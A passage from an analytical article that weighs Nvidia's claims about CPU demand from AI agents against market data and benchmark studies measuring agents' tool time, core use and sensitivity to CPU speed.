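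By a rough calculation, CPUs account for only a small part of the $20 billion. Mujtaba reported an estimate that making 1,000 racks a day would generate at least $630 billion in a quarter, or about $7 million a rack. At that price, $20 billion buys around 2,900 racks containing a little over 100,000 Vera chips. At $5,000 each, those chips are worth about $0.5 billion, less than 3 percent of the total. The result depends on a leaked price and a journalist's estimate, and part of the $20 billion may have come from other equipment. But even if the CPU share were several times larger, the November figure wouldn't show that the May forecast had come true.

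### Nvidia beside Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD sell far more server CPUs than Nvidia. McCarron told Tom's Hardware that the two companies shipped nearly 20 million of their main data center processors in 2025. These are Intel's Xeon SP and AMD's EPYC, which sold for an average of about $1,125 and $1,325, respectively. If Nvidia sold 200,000 to 300,000 standalone Grace servers with two CPUs each, it sold 400,000 to 600,000 chips, probably over about three years. Its average annual sales would then be about 1 percent of what Intel and AMD ship in a year.

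Nvidia's position looks stronger if the CPUs in GPU racks are included. Four million CPUs in a year would be a fifth of the x86 number. If the leaked $5,000 price for Vera is right, each chip would also bring in almost four times the average for EPYC.

Tom's Hardware valued the x86 server CPU market at around $30 billion, so $20 billion would equal about two-thirds of it. The article's headline described Nvidia as "poised to capture two-thirds" of that market, which is misleading because Nvidia's sales would come on top of x86 sales. If x86 sales stayed at $30 billion, Nvidia would have 40 percent of a $50 billion total. Much of its share would also come from customers who got the CPUs as part of GPU racks.

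For comparison, Intel's data center and AI division had revenue of $16.8 billion in 2025, and AMD's data center division had $16.6 billion. Both totals include products other than server CPUs, such as AMD's GPUs for AI. Grace's $5 billion over 12 months is about 30 percent of either total. That is substantial for Nvidia's first data center CPU, though most of the chips probably went into GPU racks.

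The most widely quoted market shares, from Mercury Research, exclude Nvidia because they compare only Intel's and AMD's x86 chips. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD had 34.5 percent of x86 server processors, up from 27.3 percent a year earlier, and Intel had nearly all the rest, according to TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises*. Mercury tracks Arm chips separately and warns that those estimates are less certain. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead*, reported from the same data that AMD's share of all x86 processors, including those for PCs, also reached a record, at 34.1 percent.

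Even the x86 share depends on what counts as a server chip. If only EPYC and Xeon SP are counted, AMD's unit share rises to 46.4 percent. The difference implies that about a quarter of the chips in the wider count are other models, such as the cheaper processors used in networking and storage equipment. AMD's share also depends on whether it is measured in units or revenue. Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* that in the first quarter AMD earned 46.2 percent of x86 server revenue from about a third of the units.

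Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom* reported that Arm processors had a 13.2 percent share of server CPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and that their shipments had nearly doubled in a year. Nvidia was a major contributor, according to Mercury's data, because its Blackwell NVL72 racks contain Grace chips. The Arm total also includes processors that cloud companies such as Amazon design for their own data centers, so Nvidia's share is smaller than 13.2 percent.

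### What x86 sales add to the case for CPUs

Sales at Intel and AMD are better evidence on whether data centers need more CPUs, because neither company can bundle its processors with Nvidia's GPUs as Nvidia does. Demand was already strong at the end of 2025, when Intel's server shipments grew at nearly twice the usual rate for the season and AMD's at more than three times the usual rate, McCarron said in HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*. Both companies told investors to expect an even stronger 2026. In the spring, they still described the outlook for the rest of the year as strong, according to TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record*.

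Server processor shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 20 percent higher than a year earlier, TechRadar reported. If that rate held for a year and applied equally to the main data center chips, shipments of EPYC and Xeon SP processors would rise by about 4 million, which is more than all the Grace chips Nvidia had shipped by May. Demand for server CPUs was rising, and x86 processors were meeting a large part of it.

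How much of this growth came from agents is less clear. Mercury attributed it to both data center processors and chips for networking and storage. Agents running code in sandboxes would mostly increase demand for the data center processors. Higher sales of networking and storage chips suggest a broader cause, such as the boom in data center construction, since every new GPU machine also needs host CPUs, storage and network equipment. Shipment data can't separate these uses, because the same EPYC chip can run a payroll database or an agent's tools.

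### Estimates of the future market

In May, Kress told Nvidia's investors that Vera gave the company access to a new total addressable market (TAM) of $200 billion, "a market we have never addressed before". A TAM is a company's estimate of the yearly sales open to all sellers of a product, not a forecast of its own sales. Her claim that Nvidia had never addressed this market fits poorly with Buck's remark two months later that it had shipped hundreds of thousands of standalone servers, which would mean it had been in the market for some time.

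Kress also gave no year for the $200 billion. Heise reported it as a yearly amount, the normal meaning of the term, but the market is growing so fast that the year matters. Bernstein, an investment research firm, put the server CPU market at roughly $37 billion in 2025, according to Asuncion. Tom's Hardware's figure of $30 billion is lower, at least partly because it covers only x86.

| Estimate | Amount | Year | What it covers |
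|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | About $30 billion | Current in May 2026 | x86 server CPUs |
| Bernstein | About $37 billion | 2025 | Server CPUs |
| Industry view cited by Tom's Hardware | About $120 billion | By 2030 | Data center CPUs |
| Highest recent estimates cited by Tom's Hardware | Up to $170 billion | Not given, probably 2030 | Data center CPUs |
| Nvidia | $200 billion | Not given | The market open to Vera |

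From Bernstein's $37 billion, the market would have to grow by about 27 percent a year to reach $120 billion in 2030, 36 percent to reach $170 billion, and 40 percent to reach Nvidia's $200 billion. The two outside estimates are also very optimistic for a mature product, so Nvidia's is less of an outlier than it first seems. Tom's Hardware called Nvidia's figure "rather rosy", which is fair if the figure is for 2030. If it is for a later year, it might not imply the fastest growth of the three.

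The estimates may also cover different things. Huang told analysts in May that Nvidia would sell Vera in four ways: with Rubin GPUs, as a standalone CPU, in storage systems, and in security systems. If the $200 billion includes complete storage and security systems, it covers more than CPUs. If it covers only business that is new to Nvidia, as Kress's wording suggests, it should exclude the host CPUs that Nvidia already sells in its GPU racks. In that case, it would not be comparable with the $20 billion forecast, which includes those CPUs.

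Morgan Stanley estimated in April 2026 that agents could add as much as $60 billion to the market for data center CPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. It is the only estimate here that deals specifically with agents. Adding that amount to Bernstein's figure for 2025 gives $97 billion, less than half of what Nvidia claims. The rest would have to come from growth in ordinary server work, higher prices, or far more agents than Morgan Stanley expected.

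Huang seems to be counting on more agents. He told the analysts that the world has a billion human computer users and will eventually have billions of agents, each using tools much as a person uses a PC. He didn't say when this would happen or estimate how much processor time an agent needs. Processor time per agent matters as much as the number of agents, because a billion agents that each use a core for a few seconds a day need far fewer CPUs than a billion that each use one for hours.

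## Measurements of how AI agents use CPUs and GPUs

In at least six studies published in late 2025 and 2026, researchers measured where agents spend their time. Tools took anywhere from 2 percent to about 90 percent of an agent's running time. Most of the spread comes from differences in the tasks, the models and what each team counted as tool time. These figures don't measure how much CPU an agent needs, though people quote them as if they did.

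Suppose an agent takes 100 seconds over a task. The model runs for 60 seconds and a tool for the other 40. The tool spends 30 of those seconds downloading a software package, which needs almost no processing, and then keeps one core busy for 10 seconds. Three different numbers describe this task:

- **Share of elapsed time:** the tool takes 40 percent.
- **CPU utilization:** the task uses 10 percent of one core on average. On a 24-core machine, that is 0.4 percent of the total, so a utilization figure means little without its base.
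- **Cores needed:** 64 agents like this one need 6.4 cores on average, plus some spare cores for moments when many of them compute at once.

The share of elapsed time sets an upper limit on how much time a faster CPU can save. In this example, a CPU twice as fast would save only 5 of the 100 seconds, because it wouldn't speed up the download. The number of cores determines how many CPUs a data center has to buy.

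### Where the figure of 90.6 percent comes from

In *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, Raj, Wang and Krishna (2025) found that tool processing on CPUs took up to 90.6 percent of the time needed to answer a request, the highest figure in the six studies. Wang works at Intel, and Raj did the research during an internship there. AMD cites the paper in a sales document, *Why is everyone talking about CPUs and agentic AI* (2026).

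Raj and colleagues tested five systems on a machine with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU. The 90.6 percent comes from Haystack, which answers questions from a collection of documents. Before the model writes an answer, the CPU searches 305 gigabytes of web text. This exact search compares the question with every entry instead of using an index to skip most of them. The team chose it because earlier research had found that it led to more accurate answers, and ran it on the CPU because the collection was too big for the GPU's memory.

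The search took 6 to 8 seconds, or 84.5 to 90.6 percent of the total, while the model took less than half a second. A faster approximate search or a slower model would have lowered that share considerably. Haystack also follows a fixed sequence of one search and one answer instead of a loop, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here.

Their coding test, in which an agent wrote programs and ran them, is closer to what Codex does. Tools took 43.8, 64.7 or 78.7 percent of the time, depending on the set of problems. These shares are still high, but they are a better starting point for judging Nvidia's argument than the 90.6 percent figure.

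### What happens when many requests arrive at once

A data center rarely runs one agent at a time, so Raj and colleagues also sent up to 128 requests at once. One of their systems searches the web, uses the CPU to shorten the pages it finds, and passes the result to a model. The average time to shorten the pages rose from 2.9 seconds with 64 simultaneous requests to 6.3 seconds with 128, because there were more processes than the 48 cores could run at once. The GPU also slowed down, from 2.6 to 3.9 seconds per request, partly because its memory was filling up, so more CPU cores would have removed only part of the delay.

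They then tried to reduce the delay with better scheduling on the same hardware. Their first method, CPU and GPU-Aware Micro-batching (CGAM), limits how many requests run together. It splits 128 requests into two groups of 64 and finishes one group before starting the other. The median waiting time for the web search system fell by a factor of 2.1, from 11.21 to 5.32 seconds, and it fell by a factor of 1.9 for document search and 1.7 for coding.

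These gains helped only half of the users get their answers sooner. The slowest requests took about as long as before, so the machine didn't finish the whole set any faster.

The second method, Mixed Agentic Workload Scheduling (MAWS), is for a mix of requests that need a lot of CPU work and requests that mostly need the model. It handles the model-heavy requests with lightweight threads, which leaves more of the CPU for the others. By itself, MAWS barely changed the median time but improved the slowest times by a factor of 1.17. The paper's headline gain of 1.41 for mixed requests comes from using both methods together on 256 requests.

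*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule that limits the number of tools running at once to the number of CPU cores. Document questions finished 3.2 times faster on average, but coding tasks took 2.8 times longer. Coding tools probably spend much of their time waiting for something other than the CPU, so making them queue for a core wastes time. An operator with slow agents may need a different scheduling rule, chosen to suit the work the agents do.

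Raj and colleagues also measured energy use on a second machine, with an AMD CPU and an Nvidia H200 GPU. For the web search system, the CPU's share of the energy used above idle rose from 20 percent with one request to 44 percent with 128. A later version of the paper repeats the measurement on a machine with a Grace CPU and an H200, the only one of these tests to use an Nvidia CPU. There, the CPU used 61 percent of the energy for document search. For coding, it used 10 to 16 percent with up to eight requests and 33 percent with 128. CPUs can therefore use a substantial share of the energy when many agents share a machine, though for coding the GPU still used at least twice as much as the CPU.

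Nvidia's tokens-per-dollar argument lacks a figure for the share of time that GPUs in a busy data center spend waiting for CPUs. None of the six studies supplies it, and tests on single machines can't measure it.

### How much time coding agents spend on tools

Five of the six studies tested coding agents under controlled conditions, and the sixth recorded developers at work. Choi and colleagues tested an agent on three sets of programming problems. The agent called Google's Gemini 3 Flash over the internet and ran its tools on a rented machine with 24 virtual AMD cores. Local tools took 39 percent of the time, but CPU use averaged only 22 percent over the whole task.

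That 22 percent is apparently a share of one core, not of the whole machine. The same study reports average CPU use of 86 percent for document questions, where searches kept roughly one or two cores busy 62 percent of the time. These figures are consistent only if 100 percent means one full core.

In *AgentCgroup* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues report that work outside the model took 55 to 60 percent of the total time. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 144 tasks that involved fixing real software, using Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet for 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU for 111. The tools ran on a 24-core Intel desktop processor. Setting up the container (the sandbox for each task) and starting the agent took 31 to 48 percent of the total time, while tools took 13 to 24 percent.

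Most of the setup time went to adjusting file ownership in container images that averaged 3.5 gigabytes. The measurement excludes the time to download the images. An operator could probably avoid much of the setup delay by preparing containers before users need them, so it is weak evidence that agents need faster CPUs. Excluding setup, tools took an average of 20 percent of the time with Haiku and 35 percent with GLM.

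An agent's CPU use also depends on its framework, the software that runs its loop. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) compared ten frameworks on the same 11 programming tasks, all using a DeepSeek model over the internet. Tools took 22 to 43 percent of the time, depending on the framework. MetaGPT started a median of 117 programs per tool call, while CAMEL started three. A company could therefore change its CPU needs noticeably by switching frameworks.

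Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, found the lowest shares of time for tools. They ran Claude Code with two mid-sized open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on two Nvidia H100 GPUs and an Intel server CPU. Across five sets of tasks, the model took 71 to 98 percent of the time. Tools took 2 to 4 percent in one set of data analysis tasks, up to 18 percent in software engineering, and 29 percent in GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves a lot of web browsing.

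These tests are all benchmarks with fairly short, well-defined tasks. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) instead collected logs of their own and other developers' daily work with Claude Code and Codex. The logs cover 43 people, about 4,300 sessions and more than 430,000 tool calls. Tool calls took 59.8 percent of the time between a user's request and the final answer, a higher share than in any of the controlled coding tests except those by Raj and colleagues.

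| Study | Tasks | Model | Where the tools ran | Time in tools | Average CPU use (100% = one core) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Document questions | Several | 48-core Intel CPU | 84.5–90.6% | Not given |
| Raj and colleagues | Coding | Several | 48-core Intel CPU | 43.8–78.7% | Not given |
| Choi and colleagues | Document questions | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 virtual AMD cores | 62% | 86% |
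| Choi and colleagues | Coding | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 virtual AMD cores | 39% | 22% |
| Choi and colleagues | Web search | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 virtual AMD cores | 10.5% | 14% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Coding | Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7-Flash | 24-core Intel CPU | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for setup | 7.6–13.2% |
| Hong | Coding | DeepSeek | Server with four Intel CPUs | 22–43% | Not given |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five benchmarks | Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma4-31B | Intel server CPU | 2–29% | Not given |
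| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' daily work | Claude and GPT models | Developers' own setups | 59.8% | Not given |

### Why the shares differ so much

The task explains much of the difference between measurements, but results differ even for similar tasks. Raj and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both used the problem sets APPS and BigCodeBench. Choi and colleagues found that tools took an average of 39 percent of the time across three coding sets, including these two. If tools had taken the same share of the time on APPS and BigCodeBench as Raj and colleagues measured, the average would have been at least 48 percent, even with no tool time on the third set.

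One likely reason is the speed of the model, because the tools' share of the time also depends on how long the model takes. If a task spends 61 seconds in the model and 39 in tools, making the model twice as fast raises the tools' share from 39 to 56 percent, even though the CPU does the same work. Using a model over the internet also adds network delays and queues, which make the tools' share smaller.

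As GPUs get faster, agents return to their tools sooner and more tool calls overlap, which supports part of Nvidia's argument. Choi and colleagues tested the reverse by slowing the model's answers to a third of their speed. When many coding agents shared only two cores, the share of time the tools hit their CPU limit fell from 78 to 41 percent. So a data center that upgrades only its GPUs can run short of CPU capacity even if the number of tasks stays the same.

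The measurements also differ because some teams count waiting for outside services as tool time, even though it uses no local CPU. Choi and colleagues separated this waiting from local tool use in their web search tests, where agents spent 49 percent of the time waiting for outside web services and 10.5 percent on local tools. The 29 percent for GAIA in the study by Yuan and colleagues includes time spent fetching web pages. One of the systems tested by Raj and colleagues sends its calculations to the online calculator WolframAlpha, which takes 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. Raj and colleagues count this as tool processing on CPUs, but the processing happens on WolframAlpha's computers. When they sent many such requests at once, the calls took hardly any longer, which is consistent with the local CPU doing almost nothing.

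In the logs collected by Zhu and colleagues, the time between a tool call and its result can also include a wait for the user to approve a command. Codex separately recorded how long commands ran. For calls with both measurements, the running time was 18.6 percent less than the full time between call and result. The researchers suspect that approvals caused many of the longest gaps. Some tools only ask the user a question, and the time the user takes to answer counts as tool time.

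Calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of the tool calls in those logs but 85 percent of tool time. The median call took 0.3 seconds, and the average was about 18 seconds. Much of this time may also be spent waiting. About three-quarters of Codex's tool time went to a tool that often just waits for an earlier command to finish. That command may be keeping many cores busy, or it may itself be waiting. The logs record times but not CPU use, so they can't show which is more common.

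Using faster cores to speed up the short calls would barely change how long developers wait. A faster CPU would have to shorten the long calls, which it can do only if they are computing. Experiments that change the CPU, such as those by Adiletta and colleagues, directly test whether a faster CPU shortens them.

After an agent answers a developer, it usually does nothing until the next request. Agents in the logs spent 92.3 percent of total session time waiting for people, partly because developers left sessions open for hours or days. Many of the billions of agents that Huang forecast could therefore be idle for most of the day.

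### How many cores an agent keeps busy

Hong measured how intensively tools use the CPU by dividing each call's processor time by its duration. A value of 1 means the call kept one core busy throughout. The median was 1.41 in the most intensive framework and 0.68 in the least. Most frameworks had a median of at least 1, so a typical tool call in them did enough computation to keep a core busy.

But these are medians over calls, so a three-millisecond call counts as much as a four-second one. The typical `grep` command, which searches text, took 2.9 milliseconds. The typical `pip` command, which installs software packages, took over four seconds, and successful `pip` commands used about one second of processor time, or roughly a quarter of a core. If long calls are often like this, tools use far fewer than 1.4 cores on average over their total running time.

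The results of Choi and colleagues suggest the same. If coding agents used 22 percent of a core on average, spent 39 percent of their time in tools, and used almost no CPU the rest of the time, they used about 0.56 of a core while the tools ran.

Zheng and colleagues found even lower CPU use, averaging 13.2 percent of a core with Haiku and 7.6 percent with GLM. The test machine would run out of memory before it ran out of cores. One agent could need 2 to 4 gigabytes at its peak, so if that amount were reserved for each agent, the machine's 128 gigabytes would be enough for only 32 to 64 agents. Even 64 agents would have used less than 36 percent of the machine's CPU capacity.

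By the same calculation, a standalone Grace CPU Superchip with the maximum 960 gigabytes has enough memory for 240 to 480 such agents. At 13.2 percent of a core each, 480 agents would keep about 63 of its 144 cores busy. Grace's cores may be slower than those of the desktop processor in the study, so the agents could occupy more of them, but for this kind of work memory could still run out first. Operators can fit in more agents if they don't reserve peak memory for each, because the peaks last only a second or two.

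Disks can also be the bottleneck. When Choi and colleagues raised the rate of new requests from one every two seconds to six a second, BigCodeBench tasks took 6.4 times as long. The main cause was the disk, which was already writing data about as fast as it could at the lowest request rate. Tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in real projects, took 2.4 times as long because of a CPU bottleneck. APPS tasks didn't slow down noticeably.

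### The claim of a move from eight GPUs per CPU toward one

CPU makers describe the effect of agents as a change in the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors on April 23, 2026 that the ratio "used to be 1 to 8, and now it's 1 to 4", and that he expected it to approach parity, according to TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *CPU requirements for AI workloads are multiplying, driving intensifying shortages* linked the shift to server CPU price increases of up to 20 percent since March.

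TweakTown's *AMD CEO Lisa Su backs CPUs in Agentic AI debate* reported that Su made a similar prediction. She described the old ratio as one CPU for every four or eight GPUs and said CPUs might eventually outnumber GPUs. Both executives are well informed because they hear directly from large customers, but they are not neutral because they sell CPUs.

The studies allow a rough check. The number of cores that agents need for each GPU is

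cores per GPU = agents in progress per GPU × share of time in tools × cores busy per call

An agent is "in progress" from the moment it gets a request until it finishes, including the time it spends waiting for tools. Suppose there are 64 such agents for each GPU, they spend 39 percent of their time in tools, and each call keeps 1.4 cores busy. Then

64 × 0.39 × 1.4 ≈ 35 cores per GPU

An 88-core CPU such as Vera would serve about 2.5 GPUs. If tools took only 10 percent of the time, the agents would need about 9 cores per GPU, and the same CPU would serve about 10 GPUs.

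Only two of the inputs are measurements: the 39 percent is the average for coding from Choi and colleagues, and the 1.4 is the top of the range that Hong found. They come from different tasks, models and machines, so their product isn't a measurement. The 64 agents are an assumption, and the result is directly proportional to that number. The 10 percent is close to the share for local tools in web search, and the tests by Yuan and colleagues include both higher and lower values.

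### Reasons to expect fewer cores

The figure of 1.4 cores is probably too high for this purpose, because it describes a typical call rather than the total time in tools. Multiplying the number of agents by their average CPU use is safer, because the average already includes time spent waiting. With the 22 percent from Choi and colleagues, 64 coding agents need about 14 cores instead of 35, and one 88-core CPU serves about six GPUs. With the averages from Zheng and colleagues, 64 agents need 5 to 8 cores.

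Another result from Choi and colleagues supports the lower numbers. SWE-bench tasks probably took about 95 seconds each, so with one new task starting every second, about 95 agents were running at once. At that load, the machine's 24 virtual cores were not fully busy, even at peak moments. At the same ratio, 64 agents would need at most about 16 virtual cores.

The assumption of 64 agents per GPU may also be too high. A GPU can reuse its earlier work on an agent's prompt only while the results stay in its memory. Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents on their two H100s until this memory ran out. With 15 agents working on command-line tasks, the GPUs could reuse 99 percent of the stored text. With 20 agents, they could reuse only 17 percent, and each agent's output was generated at little more than half the speed. In data analysis, the memory ran out somewhere between 5 and 10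 agents. Both limits are well under 64 agents per GPU.

*SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents, puts the memory for one agent at 2 to 12 gigabytes for a model with around 70 billion parameters and a prompt of about 32,000 tokens. 64 agents would therefore need 128 to 768 gigabytes, and the upper figure is far more than one H100 or B200 holds. Real prompts can be longer. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, the median step reused about 119,000 tokens.

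Data centers can get around this limit by moving an agent's stored results to cheaper memory while it waits for a tool, using newer GPUs with more memory, or running models that need less memory per token. So 64 agents per GPU is possible for some services, but the published tests don't show that it is typical.

### Reasons to expect more cores

The formula gives an average, but a data center also has to handle busier moments. If 64 agents each spend 39 percent of their time using tools, independently of one another, about 25 are using tools on average. The number will fairly often be close to 29 and occasionally reach 33. Covering 33 agents at 1.4 cores each takes about 46 cores, so one 88-core CPU serves 1.9 GPUs instead of 2.5. Tool calls also vary in how many cores they use, so more spare cores are needed.

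Faster models also increase the need for CPU cores. If the model in the 39 percent example ran twice as fast, with still 64 agents per GPU, tools would take 56 percent of the time and the agents would need about 50 cores.

| Assumptions | Cores per GPU | GPUs per 88-core CPU |
|---|---|---|
| 64 agents, model twice as fast (56% in tools), 1.4 cores per call | 50 | 1.8 |
| 64 agents, 39% in tools, 1.4 cores per call, with a reserve for busy moments | 46 | 1.9 |
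| 64 agents, 39% in tools, 1.4 cores per call | 35 | 2.5 |
| 64 agents, average CPU use of 22% of a core | 14 | 6.3 |
| 64 agents, 10% in tools, 1.4 cores per call | 9 | 9.8 |
| 64 agents, average CPU use of 7.6–13.2% of a core | 5–8 | 10–18 |
| 7.5 agents, 39% in tools, 1.4 cores per call | 4 | 21 |

None of these cases reaches one CPU per GPU. Each GPU would have to serve about 160 agents to keep all 88 cores of one CPU busy with the original inputs, or 400 with an average CPU use of 22 percent. Reinforcement learning could come closer because a training run can start very many sandboxes at once, but none of the six studies measured it.

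### What the ratio leaves out

The past ratios that Tan and Su quoted count host CPUs, and the cores in the table are in addition to those. An NVL72 rack already has one CPU for every two GPUs, so adding one 88-core CPU for every 2.5 GPUs brings the total to 0.9 CPUs per GPU, close to parity. With an average CPU use of 22 percent, the total is about 0.66. Parity therefore reasonably describes some data centers with Nvidia's racks and heavy coding work, but more than half of the CPUs would be there even if no one ran agents.

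Some of the agents' work might also fit on the host CPUs. A Grace NVL72 rack has 36 CPU cores for each GPU, about the same as the 35 in the first calculation. Those cores already have other work, and an operator may not want to run code written by a model on the machine that controls its GPUs. Still, a customer with light agent use might not need separate CPU servers.

CPUs also vary widely in core count, so the ratio of CPUs to GPUs could change a lot even if agents needed the same amount of processing. At 35 cores per GPU, a 48-core CPU like the one Raj and colleagues used serves 1.4 GPUs, while a 192-core CPU serves 5.5. Cores differ in speed too, so even cores per GPU is only a rough measure.

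In *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), AMD argues that customers should put the extra CPUs in separate racks instead of adding them to GPU servers. In October it presented one such rack, Helion, which holds up to 32,768 CPU cores and 16 GPUs, according to Udinmwen's *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (2026). That is 2,048 cores for each GPU in the rack, nearly 60 times the 35 in the worked example, but most of the GPUs it supports would be in other racks. At 35 cores per GPU, one full Helion rack could run the tools for about 940 GPUs, or 13 NVL72 racks.

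Separate racks let a customer add CPU capacity as its agents need it, without buying more GPUs. They also put a network between the model and its tools, which an agent crosses at every step. Analysts quoted in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026) expected the separation to improve GPU use, but warned that the extra network traffic could offset some of the savings.

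## Experiments that vary the CPU

Researchers can find out whether a better CPU would speed up an agent's tools by repeating the same work with more cores, faster cores or faster memory. Just timing the tools doesn't show this. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026, some on host CPUs and others on the CPUs that run tools.

### Too few cores for the GPUs

In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) limited how many CPU cores a server with four or eight Nvidia H100 GPUs could use. They ran two Llama 3.1 models and one Qwen3 model with vLLM, popular software for serving language models. The tests involved no tool use, so the CPUs only had to prepare prompts and direct the GPUs.

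In the experiments, a shortage of CPU cores delayed the GPUs in several ways. At every step of an agent's task, vLLM converts the whole prompt into tokens again, even when the GPUs can reuse their earlier work on nearly all of it. In one test, each request added 256 tokens to a long prompt that the GPUs had already processed, and converting the text took up to about 80 percent of the time before the model's first output token.

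The conversion also spreads over many cores, so it competes with the processes that start each operation on the GPUs. When several GPUs share a model, they regularly exchange results, and all of them wait for the slowest. If one process starts its GPU a millisecond late, every other GPU loses a millisecond. vLLM's scheduler also can't send new instructions until every GPU's process has read the previous ones. While waiting, these processes keep checking instead of sleeping, which uses CPU time that other processes need.

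The researchers tried five allocations:

| Rule | Cores with 4 GPUs | Cores with 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One more core than GPUs | 5 | 9 |
| Two more cores than GPUs | 6 | 10 |
| Two cores per GPU | 8 | 16 |
| Four cores per GPU | 16 | 32 |
| Eight cores per GPU | 32 | 64 |

They kept the server busy with 2 to 16 requests a second and timed a separate test prompt of about 2,800 tokens. Moving from the smallest allocation of CPU cores to a large one cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11. In some settings with few cores, the test prompt got no answer within 200 seconds. vLLM needs at least two more processes than there are GPUs, so the smallest allocation forces some processes to share a core. But even with a core for each process, the wait averaged 2.63 times as long as with plenty of cores.

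The GPUs' own calculations took almost exactly as long with 6 CPU cores as with 32, but exchanging results between GPUs took 3.47 times as long with 6. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts a GPU as busy while it waits for this exchange, so an operator who relies on it could miss much of the idle time that Nvidia's tokens-per-dollar argument is about.

A faster program for converting text to tokens helped only up to a point. With it, the largest model could handle 16 requests a second on five cores, a load at which it had previously timed out. The wait was still 2.13 times as long as with plenty of cores, and the server failed again at 28 requests a second.

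Chung and colleagues also examined 4.65 million job records from two university computing clusters in 2024. On one cluster, some users had requested a single CPU core for four or eight H100 GPUs. The default was one core per task, and users may not have known to ask for more. The researchers conclude that jobs with fewer than four to eight cores per GPU risk a slowdown, but that shortages are rare when a job has a whole server to itself.

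Most buyers of Nvidia's racks have many more CPU cores per GPU than the low counts that caused problems in the experiment. A Grace NVL72 rack has 36 cores per GPU, and Amazon's server with eight H100s has 24 vCPUs per GPU. The experiment is strong evidence against giving GPUs very few cores, but it doesn't show that a customer with 36 per GPU would gain from more. At 64 cores, the largest number tested, responses were occasionally slightly slower than with fewer cores.

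All the servers had Intel CPUs. Chung and colleagues expect similar bottlenecks on Grace but warn that the results may differ, because Grace's cores behave differently when they start work on a GPU.

### Faster host CPUs

*TaxBreak* (2026) compares two servers with GPUs of the same generation and different Intel CPUs, using six CPU cores on each. The newer CPU spent 10 to 29 percent less time starting operations on the GPU. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, ran up to 14 percent faster with the newer CPU, even though that server's GPU had a lower clock speed. Such models gain more because they split their work into many small GPU operations, and the CPU has to start each one.

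The newer CPU's maximum clock speed was only about 5 percent higher, so other differences between the machines probably contributed. The CPU also started every operation separately in these tests. vLLM can instead record a sequence of operations and replay it with one command, and a faster CPU would probably help less in that mode. The paper concludes that more cores don't help, because a single core does all of this work. That is a reasonable inference for one stream of requests, but the experiment didn't test it, since both servers used six cores. Chung and colleagues did find that more cores helped when many requests arrived at once.

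An older comparison, *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025), includes Grace. Starting an empty operation took 2,772 nanoseconds on a Grace Hopper module, 2,375 on a server with an Intel CPU and 2,261 on one with an AMD CPU, so Grace took 17 to 23 percent longer than the x86 processors. The paper suggests that Grace's individual cores may be slower, or that the delay comes from how the module manages memory. Starting operations is only a small part of a host CPU's job, but Nvidia's argument for fast cores should apply to it.

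### More cores for the tools

The benefit of giving tools more cores depends heavily on the task. Choi and colleagues ran three kinds of agents, with a new request every two seconds, and increased the cores available to their tools from two to eight. Questions about documents finished 13 times faster because searches had been queuing for the CPU. Web searches finished only 1.04 times faster.

Coding tasks finished 1.88 times faster. When the researchers made the model three times slower, the speedup fell to 1.09 times because fewer tool calls overlapped.

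A single demanding tool can also use many cores. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, present AgentSysBench, a set of ten agent applications with software for measuring them. They ran the Codex agent on ten tasks, chosen because their code needs heavy computation, and gave each sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. In the three tasks they show, more cores shortened the tools' running time until the model became the main source of delay. Because of how the tasks were chosen, this result is a poor guide to ordinary coding sessions.

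### One agent with faster cores or faster memory

Adiletta and colleagues ran the most direct test of which CPU features help an agent, using the eight fast cores of a desktop processor, Intel's Core i9-14900KS. They recorded an agent working through 39 programming tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They then replayed the same model outputs under different CPU settings, so that the agent made the same tool calls every time. They subtracted the simulated GPU time from the results.

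Their eight experiments varied the number of cores, the core frequency (how many cycles a core completes each second), and the data rate of the memory. They also varied the "uncore" frequency, which sets the speed of the shared cache and the connections between the cores and memory. The table shows how much faster the median task finished.

| Change | One agent | Eight agents, one core each |
|---|---|---|
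| Core frequency from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz | 1.15 times | 1.34 times |
| Uncore frequency from 1 GHz to 3 or 4 GHz | Up to 1.05 times | Up to 1.15 times |
| Memory data rate doubled | Within about 1% | Not tested |
| Cores for the agent, from 1 to 4 | 1.03–1.05 times | Not applicable |

For one agent, core frequency mattered most, but even its effect was small. Suppose a share *f* of the CPU-side time shrinks in proportion to the clock speed and the rest doesn't change. Raising the frequency by a factor of 2.2 then gives

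speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / 2.2)

The paper's exact speedup, 1.154, means that *f* is about 24 percent. Neither faster cores nor faster memory shortened the other three-quarters or so of the time, so much of it was probably spent waiting for downloads, disks or other programs.

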